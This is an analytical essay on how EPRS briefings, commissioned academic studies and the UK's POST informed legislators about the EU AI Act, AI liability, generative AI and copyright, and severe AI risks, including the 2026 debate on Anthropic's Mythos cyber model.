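- An initial appraisal examines an impact assessment, the document in which the Commission describes a problem, compares ways to deal with it and estimates their effects.

Hubert Dalli wrote the initial appraisal for the AI Act in July 2021, three months after the proposal. EPRS's *Topical Digest* presents it as a first analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of the Commission's assessment. The Commission had named six problems, including risks to safety and fundamental rights, authorities without the powers or resources to enforce the rules, and public mistrust that would slow the adoption of AI. It attributed them to the technology's opacity, complexity, continuous adaptation, autonomous behaviour and dependence on data.

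The appraisal came out in July 2021, only a month after the internal market committee had appointed Brando Benifei as rapporteur, so members could still question the Commission's reasoning before they began to amend the bill. But Madiega's first briefing, four months later, mentioned the appraisal only in a footnote and a reading list. He repeated the Commission's six problems without including any of Dalli's comments on the assessment, so members had to look those up separately.

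### The bill before ChatGPT

In September 2021, Madiega and his colleague Mildebrath published an in-depth analysis of facial recognition. According to *Topical Digest*, the analysis described the technology, its uses and economics, and its effects on fundamental rights. It then covered the EU rules that already applied, the Commission's proposal and the approaches of other countries. The proposal would have stopped the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Other uses, such as at borders or in schools, would have remained legal if the systems met safety requirements.

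In October 2021, a few weeks after the paper, the plenary passed a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law that called for a ban on automated recognition in public spaces. It did not vote on the AI Act itself until June 2023, 21 months after the paper, when members asked for a wider ban than the Commission had proposed. Their ban would have covered both real-time identification and the later analysis of recordings, with an exception for recordings in cases of severe crime. Members also had a study on biometrics that the Parliament had commissioned from outside authors, and a call from the EU's data protection authorities for a general ban, so the paper's early date alone is not evidence that it influenced them.

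The European Parliament's November 2021 briefing also came early in the legislative process. The internal market committee was only provisionally in charge, Benifei had not yet published a draft report, and governments in the Council were still questioning the definition of AI. Madiega explained the four risk classes, the planned fines and the authorities that would enforce the law, then devoted about three pages to the opinions of companies, civil society groups and academics.

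Madiega's treatment of costs is typical of the format. The Centre for Data Innovation estimated that the bill would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Madiega noted that the centre represented large online platforms, and that experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies and other economists disputed the figures, but he did not say who was right. This is impartial, and useful to a member who has just heard the number from a lobbyist, but the member still cannot judge whether the estimate is roughly correct or far too high.

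This edition contains very little on general-purpose AI. Madiega reported a complaint by the European Enterprises Alliance, an industry group, that companies did not know who in the supply chain would be responsible for what. The uncertainty was greatest for suppliers of general-purpose software interfaces or open-source models, because customers might put them to high-risk uses the supplier never intended. For example, a supplier might sell access to a language model without knowing that an employer will use it to rank job applicants. The Big Data Value Association, also an industry group, asked a related question about AI components that one company trains and another builds into its product.

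Both groups wanted to know what the law would require of their members. Madiega's summary of the academic debate does not mention the problem. The scholars he cited criticised the definition of AI, the right of most companies to assess their own high-risk systems, and the lack of a way for individuals to complain. The only "systemic" risks the briefing mentions are environmental, and it does not discuss help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control.

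One reason is the format. A briefing that explains a bill article by article tends to miss what the bill leaves out, and the Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. But in August 2021, researchers at Stanford University had already published a long paper on the opportunities and risks of "foundation models", their term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Madiega linked to that paper in his June 2023 edition. A link in November 2021 could have alerted members to the gap while they still had a year and a half to fill it.

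Madiega also wrote a briefing on regulatory sandboxes, which EPRS published in the first half of 2022, before either the Council or the Parliament had adopted a position. The Commission's proposal allowed member states to set up these test environments, and the final act requires at least one at national level. The November 2021 briefing had reported a similar demand from the European Digital SME Alliance, which wanted mandatory sandboxes in all member states. EPRS therefore told members about the demand before Parliament adopted its position, though the alliance could also lobby them directly.

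### The Parliament's vote in 2023

By March 2023 the Council had a position that included rules on general-purpose AI, and the Parliament did not. Disagreements over which uses were high-risk had slowed the Parliament's talks, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023), and how to treat systems with many possible uses was another hard question. Linklaters' *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* describes how the rise of ChatGPT had disrupted the debate.

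EPRS responded that month with several short publications. In one, Cesluk-Grajewski (2023) described the potential of the new tools in industry, agriculture, health and education. On 23 March, EPRS listed recent think-tank papers for members on its blog, including the Brookings Institution's early thoughts on regulating generative AI and a Rand Corporation paper on the challenges AI poses to US national security.

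Madiega's "At a glance" note, *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (2023), followed on 30 March. It begins with the distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence. The distinction helps little with ChatGPT, which could already do many different tasks but was far from matching people at every one of them. Its summary lists concerns about privacy, intellectual property, liability, accountability and disinformation, and advises lawmakers to balance safeguards against the technology's benefits.

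The note came out about six weeks before the committees voted on the bill and eleven weeks before the plenary did. Of everything EPRS published on general-purpose AI, it had the best chance of informing the Parliament's decisions. Its summary does not mention severe risks, although they were in the news. The day before the note appeared, Reuters had reported that Elon Musk and a group of experts wanted companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model.

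The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. EPRS published a note on it that month, after the committees had agreed on the text. The second edition of Madiega's briefing came out after the plenary vote, which it reports as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. It could help the few members who would negotiate with the Council, but for most of the others it explained a text they had already voted on.

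It did so in much more detail than before. In that June's edition, Madiega explained that members wanted several layers of rules. Makers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce the risks of their models, meet design and environmental requirements, and register the models in an EU database. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the models not to produce illegal material, and publish information about the copyrighted works used in training. All makers of foundation models would have to give companies building on their models enough information to comply with the act.

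This edition also has the most on severe risks, though only one sentence, in a box on the latest debates. Madiega wrote of "concerns that AI poses societal-scale risks similar to nuclear weapons" and of calls by civil society organisations, AI experts and technology executives for a pause. He linked to a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as the source for the concerns. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

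Madiega's paraphrase leaves out the word "extinction", so a member who did not follow the link would have missed the signatories' main claim. He also does not explain how AI might cause harm on this scale or say whether other experts agreed. In the same box, he gives more space to the warning that strict duties for foundation models could discourage investment in Europe.

People disagreed about the risks of language models. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that Madiega cited in all four editions, called for rules on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT became popular, but it dismissed talk of language models as a threat to humanity as "a red herring" that distracted from harm people were already suffering. The June 2023 edition cites only the group's August 2021 submission to the Commission. Nearly the whole section on interest groups dates from that year, so the opinions in it are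 about a bill without rules for general-purpose AI.

The edition also dates the Council's position to December 2021 in the overview on the first page, but correctly to December 2022 in the main text. The mistake matters because a member who read only the overview would have thought that governments had agreed on their position before ChatGPT existed.

### The 2024 editions

The third edition came out in March 2024, just before the plenary voted on the final act. By then, negotiators had settled the text in December and two committees had endorsed it in February by 71 votes to 8. In practice, members could only accept or reject the agreement, but the briefing could help them understand it before they voted.

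The edition that the European Parliament published that month now had a separate section on general-purpose AI, in which Madiega listed the act's requirements. Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Makers of models that pose a systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, ensure the models' cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

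These rules are narrower than the ones members voted for in June 2023, which would have required every maker of a foundation model to assess and reduce its risks. The final act requires this only of makers of systemic-risk models. Madiega did not point out the change, so members could notice it only by comparing the two editions. He also did not explain why the Parliament gave way. He mentioned only "protracted negotiations", although the French, German and Italian governments had openly argued in November 2023 for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models.

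The act's computing threshold is a total of 10^25 operations over the whole of a model's training, but Madiega mistakenly described it as 10^25 operations *per second*. A data centre that performs 10^18 operations per second would reach the actual threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It would need to be ten million times faster to perform 10^25 operations per second. The September 2024 edition repeats the mistake.

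In March 2024, Madiega presented three academic opinions on the new rules. Hacker thought the threshold was too high and would leave some risky models outside the strictest regime unless the Commission designated them individually. Kutterer wanted a clear method for matching risk classes to what models can do. Helberger and others wanted citizens to have additional rights against harm from AI. Hacker's and Kutterer's points are directly relevant to severe risks.

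However, the briefing no longer includes the sentence about nuclear weapons and a pause. Madiega explained systemic risk only in the act's general terms, and his example of a serious incident was a violation of fundamental rights. Recital 110 in the act's preamble is more specific. It mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and problems of human control. Members who relied on the briefing would have known that the strictest rules existed, but not that lawmakers wrote them partly to address such dangers.

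Better material was available by then. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, July 2023), written for a Berlin think tank, had sorted the risks of these models into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Madiega did not cite it in either of his 2024 editions.

The September 2024 edition, published a month after the act entered into force, changes little on general-purpose AI. Its main addition is Madiega's explanation of how the Parliament could supervise the act's implementation, by objecting to technical standards or to the Commission's detailed rules under the act, and by reviving a cross-party group on AI. He also listed areas where lawmakers were considering further legislation, such as AI in the workplace, competition among makers of generative AI, energy use and copyright.

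### The Digital Omnibus

In both 2024 editions, Madiega wrote that timely technical standards would be key to the act's success. They matter because companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by January 2025. Niestadt (2026) reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the standards were late in March 2026, along with the compliance tools for high-risk systems and the appointment of national authorities. These delays were part of the Commission's case for amending the act.

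EPRS covered the amendments faster than it had covered the act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and the page for EPRS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates from 12 February 2026, less than three months later. Madiega's first briefing on the AI Act had taken seven months. Members had about five weeks with Niestadt's analysis before the committees adopted their report on the Omnibus on 18 March. EPRS later updated the page to include the 7 May agreement between the Parliament and the Council and the Parliament's approval on 16 June.

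For the plenary vote in late March, EPRS condensed the subject into an "At a glance" note (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), which named the two rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari of Sweden and Michael McNamara of Ireland, and referred members to the longer briefing. EPRS intends the two formats to work together. A member with five minutes could read the note, and an assistant writing amendments could use the briefing.

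According to the official summary of Niestadt's briefing, the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most interest groups welcomed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms. The summary also raises concerns that the Omnibus might weaken the protection of fundamental rights by simplifying the rules, and that reopening the act might upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. It does not mention severe risks, which is understandable because the Omnibus is mostly about high-risk uses. But the Omnibus also affects some general-purpose systems. According to AKOS, those that generate text, images or sound and were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to meet the act's transparency rules for artificial content.

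### The debate on Mythos

As the Omnibus neared completion, the Parliament was debating a severe risk. The American AI company Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the company gave access to a select group of mostly American companies and to government agencies. European banks, software companies and governments could not use the model to test their defences. OpenAI had shared its cyber model with EU authorities a few days earlier.

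The internal market committee debated the cybersecurity risks of such models on 6 May 2026. Members told the Commission that EU law did not adequately address these risks, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. When the plenary debated the subject on 19 May, the centre-right, social democratic, liberal and Left groups all called for a new European strategy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). Much of the debate was about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. In *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (2026), the liberal ALDE Party linked the threat of cyberattacks to Europe's reliance on foreign cloud services and chips.

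EPRS publishes a round-up after each plenary session. For May, *Plenary round-up* (Ferguson and Sochacka, 2026) highlights the first awards of the European Order of Merit and a question session on the Middle East with the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas. A round-up serves mainly as a record, and members preparing for a debate need something published before it.

Members could have learned from Madiega's September 2024 edition that makers of systemic-risk models must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Madiega did not discuss models that find and exploit weaknesses in software, the ability that worried members about Mythos.

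He did explain that, in principle, the act does not apply to a model before its maker places it on the EU market or puts it into service. Anthropic had kept most Europeans from using Mythos, so members had reason to ask whether the act's strictest duties applied to it. If they did not, the EU would have had little legal power over a model that attackers abroad might use against European targets.

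## Studies by outside academics on AI liability and copyright

EPRS's staff explained the AI Act without recommending what members should do. The Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted firmer advice on who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. Between September 2024 and July 2025, the Parliament published studies on these questions by three law professors, all of whom recommended changes to EU law.

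### How a committee obtains a study

A committee asks for a study, and officials, usually in one of the policy departments, commission it from an outside author. The policy departments are in-house teams of experts that serve the committees. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), they write some analyses themselves and commission others, to inform committee debates and work on legislation. If a committee thinks the Commission has assessed a bill's effects poorly, it can instead ask EPRS for a complementary impact assessment to fill the gaps. EPRS's impact assessment unit may also hire an outside author.

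The legal affairs committee commissioned both of its 2025 studies through a policy department. Each study's opening pages list the committee, the author and the official in charge, but give no reason why the department chose that author. As in STOA's studies, a disclaimer makes the author solely responsible for the opinions.

Journalists sometimes omit the disclaimer. The headline of Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* attributes one professor's opinion to the European Parliament, which had not voted on his study.

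### The proposal for an AI Liability Directive

Civil liability law determines who must compensate the victim of harm. Under a fault-based rule, victims have to prove that somebody acted wrongly and that this caused the damage. With AI, both can be very hard to prove. If a diagnostic system misses a patient's tumour, the patient may never find out whether the developer or the hospital made a mistake. Under strict liability, the responsible company must pay even if it did nothing wrong.

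The Parliament called for strict liability in October 2020, in a resolution by Axel Voss, later the AIDA committee's rapporteur. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have had to pay for harm regardless of fault and to carry insurance. The Commission's milder AI Liability Directive, proposed on 28 September 2022, would have kept each country's fault-based rules but made claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise.

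The Commission also proposed extending the Product Liability Directive to software. Under that directive, producers pay for damage from defective products. The Parliament put the AI Liability Directive aside until it had passed the AI Act. By then the product liability reform was nearly law, and according to LexBlog, many governments doubted that they needed a second directive.

### Hacker's impact assessment of 2024

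The legal affairs committee asked EPRS to examine this doubt, among other questions. EPRS published the resulting study, by Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina, on 19 September 2024. Madiega had reported Hacker's criticism of the AI Act's computing threshold in March of that year.

Hacker's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024) criticises the Commission for leaving out policy options and cutting short its cost-benefit analysis, particularly for strict liability. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* names two of the missing options: strict liability with a cap on damages, and a regulation instead of a directive. A regulation applies directly throughout the EU, whereas each member state writes its own law to carry out a directive.

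Hacker concluded that the EU still needed the directive. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* explains that it is needed because the revised product liability law does not cover several kinds of harm, including discrimination and purely financial loss. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased program may have lost income but has no injury or damaged property to show.

He also wanted the directive to cover more technology:

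- **Prohibited systems:** the AI Act punishes companies that break its bans with fines, which do nothing for the victims. Hacker suggested strict liability, or presumptions of fault and causation that a company could not rebut.
- **Other software:** it is hard to say where AI ends and ordinary software begins, so he recommended eventually replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for all software.
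- **"High-impact" systems:** this new category would include general-purpose AI, whatever its use.

The last proposal, the most relevant to severe risks, would let a court presume that a breach of the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models had led to a model's harmful output. If a maker had skipped the required tests and criminals then used its model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would have an easier case against the maker. MediaLaws objected that nobody could yet tell which precautions would be enough, because the EU had not finished its code of practice for such models. The Commission published the code in July 2025, which answers part of the objection.

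Hacker was cautious about strict liability. He discussed combining strict and fault-based rules, and weighed the benefit of simpler compensation against the risk of discouraging small companies and inviting frivolous lawsuits. MediaLaws criticized him for not saying how to strike that balance.

The political argument over the directive continued after the study. In November 2024, according to MediaLaws, France, Italy and Denmark were among the governments that repeated their objections. These ranged from the directive's complexity for victims to calls for its complete withdrawal. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that members of the Parliament's internal market committee also disagreed in a debate on 28 January 2025. Two days later, the legal affairs committee held a hearing that included a presentation of Hacker's study. On 11 February,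 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the directive.

### Bertolini's study of 2025

The Commission cited the lack of agreement on a final text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, added that the Commission had proposed many digital rules in recent years and needed to simplify them first. Voss, by then rapporteur on the directive, wanted to keep working on it. In May the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged its colleagues to recommend rejection.

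Andrea Bertolini, an associate professor of private law, wrote the Parliament's next liability study, published on 24 July 2025. The legal affairs committee had asked for a critical analysis of the EU's whole approach to liability, so he was free to question the directive's basic design.

Bertolini questioned the common argument that new technology creates gaps in the law. In his example, somebody invents a time machine overnight and a user is injured the next day. No country has a law on time travel, but a judge could still decide the case under general liability rules. He concluded that victims may be protected even without a specific law, though general rules may not protect them enough. He thought lawmakers should ask whether a new rule would make outcomes more predictable, lawsuits cheaper and national laws more alike.

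He found the existing product liability law weak by this test. Few victims had sued under it and fewer had won, partly because they had to prove that the product was defective. The 2024 reform made defects easier to prove but kept the requirement. It also still excluded damage to the product itself, which may be the largest loss when an expensive autonomous machine destroys itself.

He was harsher about the AI Liability Directive. Victims would have had to prove a lot before benefiting from its presumptions, and its concept of fault fitted poorly with national rules such as those on medical malpractice. He expected courts to avoid the directive and rely on rules they already knew.

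Bertolini proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with one operator responsible to the victim. The operator would be the company that controls the system and profits from its use. If a delivery robot injured a pedestrian, for example, the delivery company would pay, and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the software supplier. The delivery company could also insure against such claims and include the cost in its prices.

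He compared four policies, including the withdrawal that the Commission had announced but not yet completed:

1. **Withdraw the directive.** Bertolini rejected this because member states would write different laws. Germany already had one on automated driving.
2. **Keep it unchanged.** He considered this even worse, since it would bring similar fragmentation and also get in the way of a better EU law.
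3. **Add a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems.** This would be an improvement.
4. **Replace it with strict liability for high-risk systems.** This was his first choice, ideally as a regulation.

MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) highlighted the verdict that the original directive was worse than no legislation. Agence Europe's headline, *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*, is more optimistic, but again attributes an outside author's opinion to the Parliament.

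Bertolini defended his first choice, strict liability, by citing broad agreement among experts and support from the Parliament. But the Parliament gave that support in 2020, before the 2024 election, and he himself reports that the internal market committee had since opposed the much milder directive. His study gives little reason to think that strict liability could have won a majority in 2025, though he may be right about the law.

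### Where the two liability studies differ

Hacker and Bertolini agreed that product liability law was not enough, that the Commission's directive was inadequate and that a regulation would be better for Europe. Both also thought strict liability should have a role.

Hacker and Bertolini disagreed about what to do with the text. Hacker wanted to extend it to more systems and keep its main tools, the disclosure of evidence and the presumptions. Bertolini thought that strict liability would make these tools largely unnecessary. His rule would cover general-purpose models only if somebody put them to a high-risk use. He was mainly concerned with compensating victims, and saw no evidence that product liability makes companies spend more on safety. Hacker's study is more useful on severe risks because he tied liability to the AI Act's safety duties for the most capable models.

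The withdrawal hurt Hacker's proposals more than Bertolini's, because many of Hacker's were amendments to the withdrawn bill. Bertolini's rule could stand as a new law, and he had at least ranked withdrawal above the original directive. Either approach would still require the Commission to propose new legislation.

### Lucchi's study of generative AI and copyright

The committee's copyright study came out on 9 July 2025 (Munch, 2025, *European Parliament publishes study on generative AI and copyright*). Its author, Nicola Lucchi of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, examined whether EU law allows companies to train AI on protected works and whether copyright protects what the AI produces.

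Whether training AI on copyrighted works is lawful depends on an exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. Lucchi (2025), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, argued that lawmakers had not designed the exception for systems that produce new texts and images. Opting out also works badly, because there is no common machine-readable way to do it and no label can reliably stay attached to every copy of a work online.

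Lucchi recommended moving towards a system in which developers need permission first, with a public register of permissions that the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, might oversee. He also considered a payment scheme set by law essential. This could be a collective licence or a levy on AI output, and collecting societies would distribute the money to authors. He wanted works produced entirely by a machine to remain without copyright.

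Requiring authors' permission is not easy to combine with a levy. A permission requirement lets authors refuse a use, while a levy normally pays them for a use they cannot prevent. Lucchi proposed strengthening authors' rights first and adding the payment scheme later.

A levy also needs a basis for dividing the money. The same month, the committee received a technical briefing on this problem, the European Parliament's *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (2025). It explains that a model still depends on the works it was trained on, but that outputs are hard to trace to particular works with current methods. Without better methods, a levy might have to pay authors by a rough measure, such as how many of their works were in the training data.

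### What the committee did with it

The legal affairs committee made its own proposals in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (25 February 2026), with Voss again as rapporteur. The committee listed Lucchi's study among its sources and agreed with him that existing copyright law was insufficient, but it did not accept his main remedies.

The committee asked for a better opt-out from AI training, with EUIPO managing a list of works that AI companies may not use. Work by an author who does nothing would remain available for training. Lucchi's register would protect that work, because it would list only the works that companies may use. The committee demanded express consent only for some uses beyond training, such as when an AI system retrieves news articles to answer a question.

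The committee also preferred voluntary licences to a payment scheme set by law. It wanted authors and publishers to remain free to refuse and negotiate their own prices, and it opposed any global licence for a flat-rate payment. But it asked the Commission to look for a way to pay them for past uses.

The committee and Lucchi agreed that purely machine-made content should remain unprotected by copyright. This was already the law, so their agreement is only weak evidence that he influenced the committee.

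In the report, the members warned that the gradual disappearance of human creativity posed an "existential risk to European society and democracy". They meant that people would lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood. In debates on AI, "existential risk" usually means a threat to humanity's survival.

### Recommendations from authors with known views

Madiega reported a disputed estimate of what the AI Act would cost and left members to decide whom to believe. Bertolini, by contrast, told them which of four policies to choose. Lucchi wrote that "the proper response is not to make copyright law fit AI" and gave members a "traffic-light" test for draft amendments. Such recommendations are more useful to a member who has to take a position, but they also make the choice of author much more important.

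The legal affairs committee had good reason to expect its two liability experts to support Voss's 2020 resolution, because both had already published their views. Bertolini had written a study for the committee in 2020 that, like his 2025 study, proposed strict liability for the single party best placed to manage the risk. The 2025 study cites the earlier one in a footnote, and he appears to count it as part of the expert agreement he relied on. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, had called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" and asked for a single regulation, with strict liability for some high-risk systems.

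It would have been hard to find experts in this small field who had not published opinions about it, since anyone who knows it well probably has. The studies also did not entirely match what the committee might have expected. In the 2023 version of his paper, Hacker wanted to apply high-risk rules to general-purpose AI only in specific high-risk uses, but in his study for the Parliament he recommended covering such systems more broadly. Bertolini told the committee that the directive its rapporteur was trying to save was worse than having no directive. Lucchi proposed a system that the committee then declined to adopt.

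These examples suggest that the authors wrote what they thought, but the committee's selection was still unbalanced. Both liability experts wanted more EU law, which several governments and another committee of the Parliament opposed at the time. The legal affairs committee could have commissioned a third study from a scholar who opposed the directive.

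## The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology

POST, the UK Parliament's technology assessment office, tells members what experts think and leaves it to the members to decide what to recommend. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee, by contrast, paid professors to recommend changes to the law. POST's AI briefings are a good test of its approach because experts disagree sharply about how likely severe risks are.

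### Staff, fellows and board

A group of members of Parliament created POST in 1989, after decades of requests for more research support. Bennett, who heads the office, writes that eight of its 13 permanent staff work on research and three on contacts with outside experts. The researchers work in four sections: biology and health, social sciences, energy and environment, and digital and physical sciences.

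POST's team is too small to include a specialist on every subject, so it gets most of its technical knowledge from universities. About 30 doctoral students join it each year as fellows for three months each, funded by outside research bodies. They do much of the research and writing under a staff member's supervision. POST can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year, and without the fellows each of its eight researchers would have to write almost four.

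The MPs and peers on POST's board reflect the balance of parties, and the national academies nominate the outside researchers. The board meets about four times a year to discuss proposals. It has less power than STOA's panel, which votes on each project. According to POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the head of the office decide what a briefing includes and are also responsible for choosing topics.

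### Thirteen weeks to a POSTnote

POST's *Latest research* describes POSTnotes as the office's flagship reports on new or complex subjects, POSTbriefs as detailed answers to more urgent needs, and rapid responses as short articles on fast-moving subjects.

A POSTnote begins as a suggestion from a member, a parliamentary team, the board or POST's own staff. After consulting Parliament's other research teams, POST ranks the suggestions by four criteria:

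- how much the briefing would help members to scrutinise, represent and legislate
- whether it would be ready before important developments
- how much POST's method would add, for example because the subject is complex
- whether the Commons or Lords library has covered the subject or plans to

The last criterion gives POST a reason not to cover a subject once a library has written about it, which may partly explain why POST has published little on frontier AI.

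Once the board has discussed a project, POST announces it and asks for contributors. The call goes to every university in the UK and usually stays open for six to eight weeks. The formal work then takes 13 weeks, and Bennett describes the schedule in detail.

| Weeks | Work on the briefing |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The fellow settles the scope with colleagues and reviews the literature. |
| 2 to 5 | The fellow interviews up to 15 people from universities, government, companies, public interest groups and Parliament. |
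| Up to 8 | The fellow and the supervisor write the first draft. |
| 8 to 10 | Two parliamentary researchers check that the draft is impartial and easy to follow. |
| 10 to 12 | Outside reviewers have ten working days to comment. |
| 13 | The head of POST and a professional editor review the text. |

The literature review gives the fellow a basic understanding of the subject and a list of people to interview, but it does not aim to be complete. The choice of interviewees therefore matters a great deal, because if none of them works on a particular risk, the fellow may never learn how strong the evidence for it is.

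The outside reviewers include the board, everyone the draft mentions by name or institution, the responsible government department or regulator, and people with different views on the subject. POST asks them to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus, so a company can correct a mistake about its product but has no right to rewrite a passage it dislikes.

The 3,600-word limit leaves about 2,100 words for the main issues. A briefing that covers seven issues therefore has about 300 words for each, which is enough to explain a disagreement but not to go through the evidence study by study. The summary does not count towards the limit, and it must make sense by itself because POST expects that busy members may read nothing else.

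The three rounds of review should catch most factual errors. They also take time, which is a problem with a fast-changing subject like AI, and POST does not normally update a briefing after publication.

### The AI briefings

POST published a general introduction to AI on 14 December 2023, after it had already written about AI in healthcare, military operations and freight transport. The introduction came more than a year after ChatGPT's release and six weeks after the British government's international summit on AI safety. EPRS had sent members of the European Parliament a short note on general-purpose AI that March.

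In *Artificial intelligence: An explainer*, Gajjar (2023) describes how AI systems learn from data and what they can do. She attributes their recent progress to more data, more computing power, investment in infrastructure and new algorithms. One model from 2020, for example, used 600,000 times as much computing power as a well-known model from 2012. She also explains how foundation models differ from systems built for one task.

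Much of the explainer covers problems that constituents were likely to raise with members. Language models produce plausible but false statements because they predict likely words and cannot tell whether a sentence is true. Training GPT-3 used about as much electricity as 477 average British households use in a year. Watermarks could help people recognise AI-generated content, but they can be easy to remove from text. Gajjar also reports a 2022 survey of 4,000 British adults, in which most people welcomed AI that detects cancer risks but worried about driverless cars and autonomous weapons.

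She left most policy questions to a POSTnote, *Policy implications of artificial intelligence*, published on 9 January 2024. POST lists it among Ansh Bhatnagar's publications. According to POST's accompanying key points, the UK had no dedicated AI law, and the government relied on existing regulators to apply general principles such as safety, fairness and accountability. Some of the people and organisations POST consulted thought this was not enough. They suggested mandatory impact assessments, bans on certain uses, and a right to have a human intervene when someone challenges an AI decision. There were also concerns that regulators lacked the necessary staff, expertise and money.

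Two weeks later, POST published a glossary of AI terms and a POSTnote on how teachers and students can use AI in schools, colleges and universities (POST's *Digital technologies*). *Artificial intelligence: What's the hype and how is it impacting society?* (Gajjar, 2024) mentions lesson planning and marking among the uses. In a more recent teaser for an article on the subject, POST says that AI tools can improve learning but that evidence on their long-term effects is "still emerging".

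A rapid response published in May 2024 covered bias, working conditions, police surveillance and copyright. One of its examples is an experimental Amazon program for ranking job applicants. The program rated men's CVs higher because it had been trained on a decade of successful applications, mostly from men.

In October 2024, three months after a general election, POST began publishing the results of a horizon scan, a search for subjects likely to reach Parliament in the next five years. Four of the articles published on 7 October have AI in their titles, and they cover governance, education, the workforce and the creative industries. The governance article covers how the UK should regulate AI when other countries are taking different approaches (POST's *Digital technologies*). An article published the next day covers cybercrime.

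POST's later work is more specialised. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) covers how British workplaces use AI and how it affects job opportunities and working conditions. On employment, the 2023 explainer had relied on a forecast by the consultancy PwC that 7% of existing UK jobs could face a high probability of automation within five years and just under 30% after twenty years.

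On 8 June 2026, POST published a rapid response on AI for cyber resilience, the ability of essential services to withstand and recover from attacks. It covers what AI can do for defenders and the problems that changing threats create. The European Parliament's debate on Mythos three weeks earlier was on a similar subject, but POST approached it mainly from the defenders' side.

POST lists 15 publications dated between 11 May and 16 July 2026. One is the article on cyber resilience, and another is about AI that estimates a person's age from a photograph. None is about frontier AI or about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

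### Severe risks and experts who disagree

In the explainer, Gajjar lists "potential existential risks" among the harms AI might cause, between false information and data security. She defines them in a footnote, quoting a Cambridge research centre, as "risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse". She mentions them again as one of several concerns about systems whose workings nobody fully understands. She does not explain how AI might cause such a disaster.

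The overview lists eight concerns, including the supply of computer chips and the working conditions of people who label training data, but does not mention existential risks. The explainer also reports that 28 countries had just signed a declaration on AI safety and that the UK was setting up an institute to test new AI. A member who read only the overview would have had little idea why governments were taking these steps.

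In the last section, Gajjar writes that experts have "varying opinions on if, how and when" AI will match or exceed human intelligence. Microsoft claimed in 2023 that some new language models were more generally intelligent than earlier ones, but she notes that others dispute this. Some experts consider human intelligence and current AI too different to compare, for example because AI cannot learn abstract concepts.

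This is impartial, but it does not help a member much. Gajjar does not say what Microsoft's evidence was, or that the company was a major investor in OpenAI. The critics appear only as "others" and "some experts", so readers have to look them up in the references. The passage also covers only what AI might become, which is just part of the argument about severe risks. Someone can doubt that superhuman AI is possible and still worry that criminals will use existing models to attack hospitals or power stations.

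Gajjar's discussion of open-source AI is much better. Publishing a model's code lets many developers find its faults and biases, and lets users adapt it to their needs. But some experts think that publishing the most capable models would also make them easier to misuse, for instance in cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Gajjar doesn't take a side on this either, but she gives the reasons for both, so a member can see what the choice involves and ask a minister about it.

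POST's rules would have allowed the same treatment of existential risk. Bennett's list of techniques for staying impartial includes using the most robust evidence, describing a range of relevant views and avoiding emotive language. POST may not draw its own conclusions, but its writing guide suggests a section on whether the evidence is good enough to support a decision. Staff do make such judgements. Gajjar's 2024 article, for example, calls bias in AI systems "well-established" and the evidence on the economy "mixed". She could have added, without recommending a policy, that the case for existential risk rested more on theoretical arguments than on observed harm, and that prominent AI researchers nevertheless took it seriously.

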